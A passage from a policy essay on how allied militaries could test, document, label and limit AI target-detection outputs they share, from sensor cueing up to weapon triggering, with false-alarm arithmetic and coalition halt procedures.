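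NATO's plan to label AI-assisted reports is tentative. Giuseppe Nobile, who heads the geospatial and space services section at NATO headquarters, said that his staff "would consider" calling such a report a "GEOINT AI assessment", or GAIA. (GEOINT is intelligence from maps and images of the earth.) AFCEA's *NATO Tests AI Capabilities Within Geospatial Intelligence* adds that NATO was testing eight AI models on its classified network and wanted all AI-processed information to remain traceable. B's officer would learn from the label that software had a part in a report, but would not know what to do about it unless the label also gave the model version and what a person had checked.

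The most developed accreditation scheme belongs to one member state, the United States. Its National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) announced an accreditation pilot in 2024 for models that analyse images, aiming to set a government standard for their robustness and reliability, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The scheme evaluates how a model was developed and tested, according to NGA (2024). By 2025 the agency had created a post for a director of AI standards, ExecutiveGov reported. In May 2026 it was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day process, after which the government would consider the models vetted for operational use, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

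An American accreditation would give B better evidence than a supplier's brochure. But it does not bind other allies, and B would need to see the test conditions. A model that changes every week can also change a lot in ninety days, so B should ask which version the agency accredited.

Allies that want to start with documentation could borrow from the first public draft of a voluntary standard for documenting AI models and datasets, published by NIST, the US standards institute. The standard is civilian, so allies would have to add military details such as sensor types, national caveats and what counts as a "launcher".

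### Three uses of the same label

The requirements should become stricter as the label gets closer to causing a strike. A's launcher detector could tell B where to point a camera, propose a target to B's officer or make one of B's weapons fire without a further decision. One way to divide the requirements would be:

| Requirement | Cueing a sensor | Nominating a target | Triggering a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
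| Purpose and limits | For deciding where to look | Named objects, terrain and weather | Also a fixed area, period and type of target |
| Documentation and tests | A's documents and results | B's own tests in similar conditions | B's own tests of the whole system, including the weapon |
| Updates | Notice afterwards | Notice first, then a retest | No change until B approves the new version |
| Provenance | Time and observation number | Also model version and analyst's doubts | The same, and the weapon rejects a label without them |
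| Confirmation | The sensor B sends | A different sensor, with written exceptions | A different sensor must agree before the weapon fires |
| Second authority | None | For serious cases | Before anyone activates the weapon |
| Logs and investigation | Sample of cues | Every recommendation, joint inquiry after a suspected mistake | Every engagement, joint review even if nothing went wrong |
| Suspension | B ignores the cues | Either state, in whole or part | Either state, through a halt that works in seconds |

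A wrong cue mostly wastes time. If A sends 50 cues a day, each takes ten minutes of drone time and a third are right, B spends about five and a half hours of drone time a day on wrong cues, such as farm trucks. B may accept that in return for finding the launchers. The greater danger is that the cue influences later decisions, as it reportedly did in Barisha. An officer who has sent a drone because of an untested label should therefore base the decision on what the drone shows, and not count the label as a second source.

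The truck example involves nominating a target, so all the requirements apply. B may be unable to meet some of them at the start of a war. It could then use A's labels only for cueing until it has the test results, which would be better than trusting the labels fully or refusing them.

Even excellent test results may not justify automatic fire against vehicles. Where launchers are rare, a system with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 could still be wrong about nearly one in five of the vehicles it flags. No responsible commander should let a weapon fire at trucks near a village on that basis. Automatic fire is easier to justify against incoming rockets, because a person may have no time to decide and few civilian objects look similar, although the Tornado's crew died because a computer misclassified their jet as a missile.

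Allies are already close to needing rules for this. Oktenli reports that Australia, Britain and the United States tested about thirty autonomous capabilities in February 2026, including a live strike by a one-way attack weapon, and that earlier exercises had shown their navies could control each other's autonomous craft. Oktenli proposes a common, tested procedure for halting any coalition system, whichever country owns it, so that B could stop a weapon acting on a bad label without first finding the right officer in A. The procedure would need very strong protection, because an enemy who obtained the halt command could stop all the coalition's weapons at once.

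### Slower, or alone

Other allies may not wait for a partner that makes all these demands. A large ally can give the strike to another partner or carry it out alone, and a small state with four aircraft has little power to insist on 3,000 test images. An enemy can keep firing its launchers while the lawyers negotiate. Governments have also committed to connecting their systems faster. *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, which NATO issued in July 2026, says the allies are developing an "interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud" and adopting powerful AI models.

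The usual reply is that distrust does more harm when allies discover it during a war. Stanley-Lockman warns that if allies build AI on different legal and policy assumptions, they may field systems that their partners cannot use, and that doubts about the integrity of information can slow decisions and weaken political unity. The National Interest similarly argues that coalition members often discover their policy disagreements only after fighting begins. Suppose B connects to A's detector without testing it, and a strike kills a farmer's family. B's parliament might then force it to reject all of A's labels, including the correct ones, in the middle of a campaign. If B had tested the detector first, it might have known to reject only the labels for covered trucks.

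This reply is persuasive for anything that allies can do in advance. Agreements, documents and tests take months of staff time but add no delay in the ten minutes before a strike, and they may save time by helping the officer see which labels need a second look. The reply is less persuasive for independent confirmation. In the earlier population of 4,000 vehicles, requiring a second detector to agree would remove most of the false alarms but miss 18 of the 180 launchers that A had found. If one in five of the remaining launchers drove off during the wait, the loss would rise to about 50. Some of those launchers might later kill allied soldiers. A commander could reasonably accept that loss near a village but not in an empty desert.

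Small states also have more influence than the objection assumes. The Dutch got the time of the Hawija attack changed because the coalition needed their bombs. An ally might have a base, a radar or images of terrain that the larger partner lacks, and it can set conditions most easily before the systems are connected. Allies can also share the work of testing. If ten of them each supplied 300 suitable images, they could together run 3,000 tests, which none could do alone.

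If the larger partner still refuses, the alternatives are expensive. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* reports that European drone makers cannot see substantial parts of the code in a supposedly open American system for operating drones. The paper calls for an independent multinational authority to certify and distribute shared military software, with source code that every participating government can read. It argues that if Washington rejects this, Europe and its closest partners should build their own system, because surrendering control could cost even more. Readable code would help B check how a drone receives its orders, but it would not reveal how often a detector mistakes pipes for launch tubes. To measure that, the authority would need labelled images from the places where its members expect to fight, and the members would have to agree to supply them.
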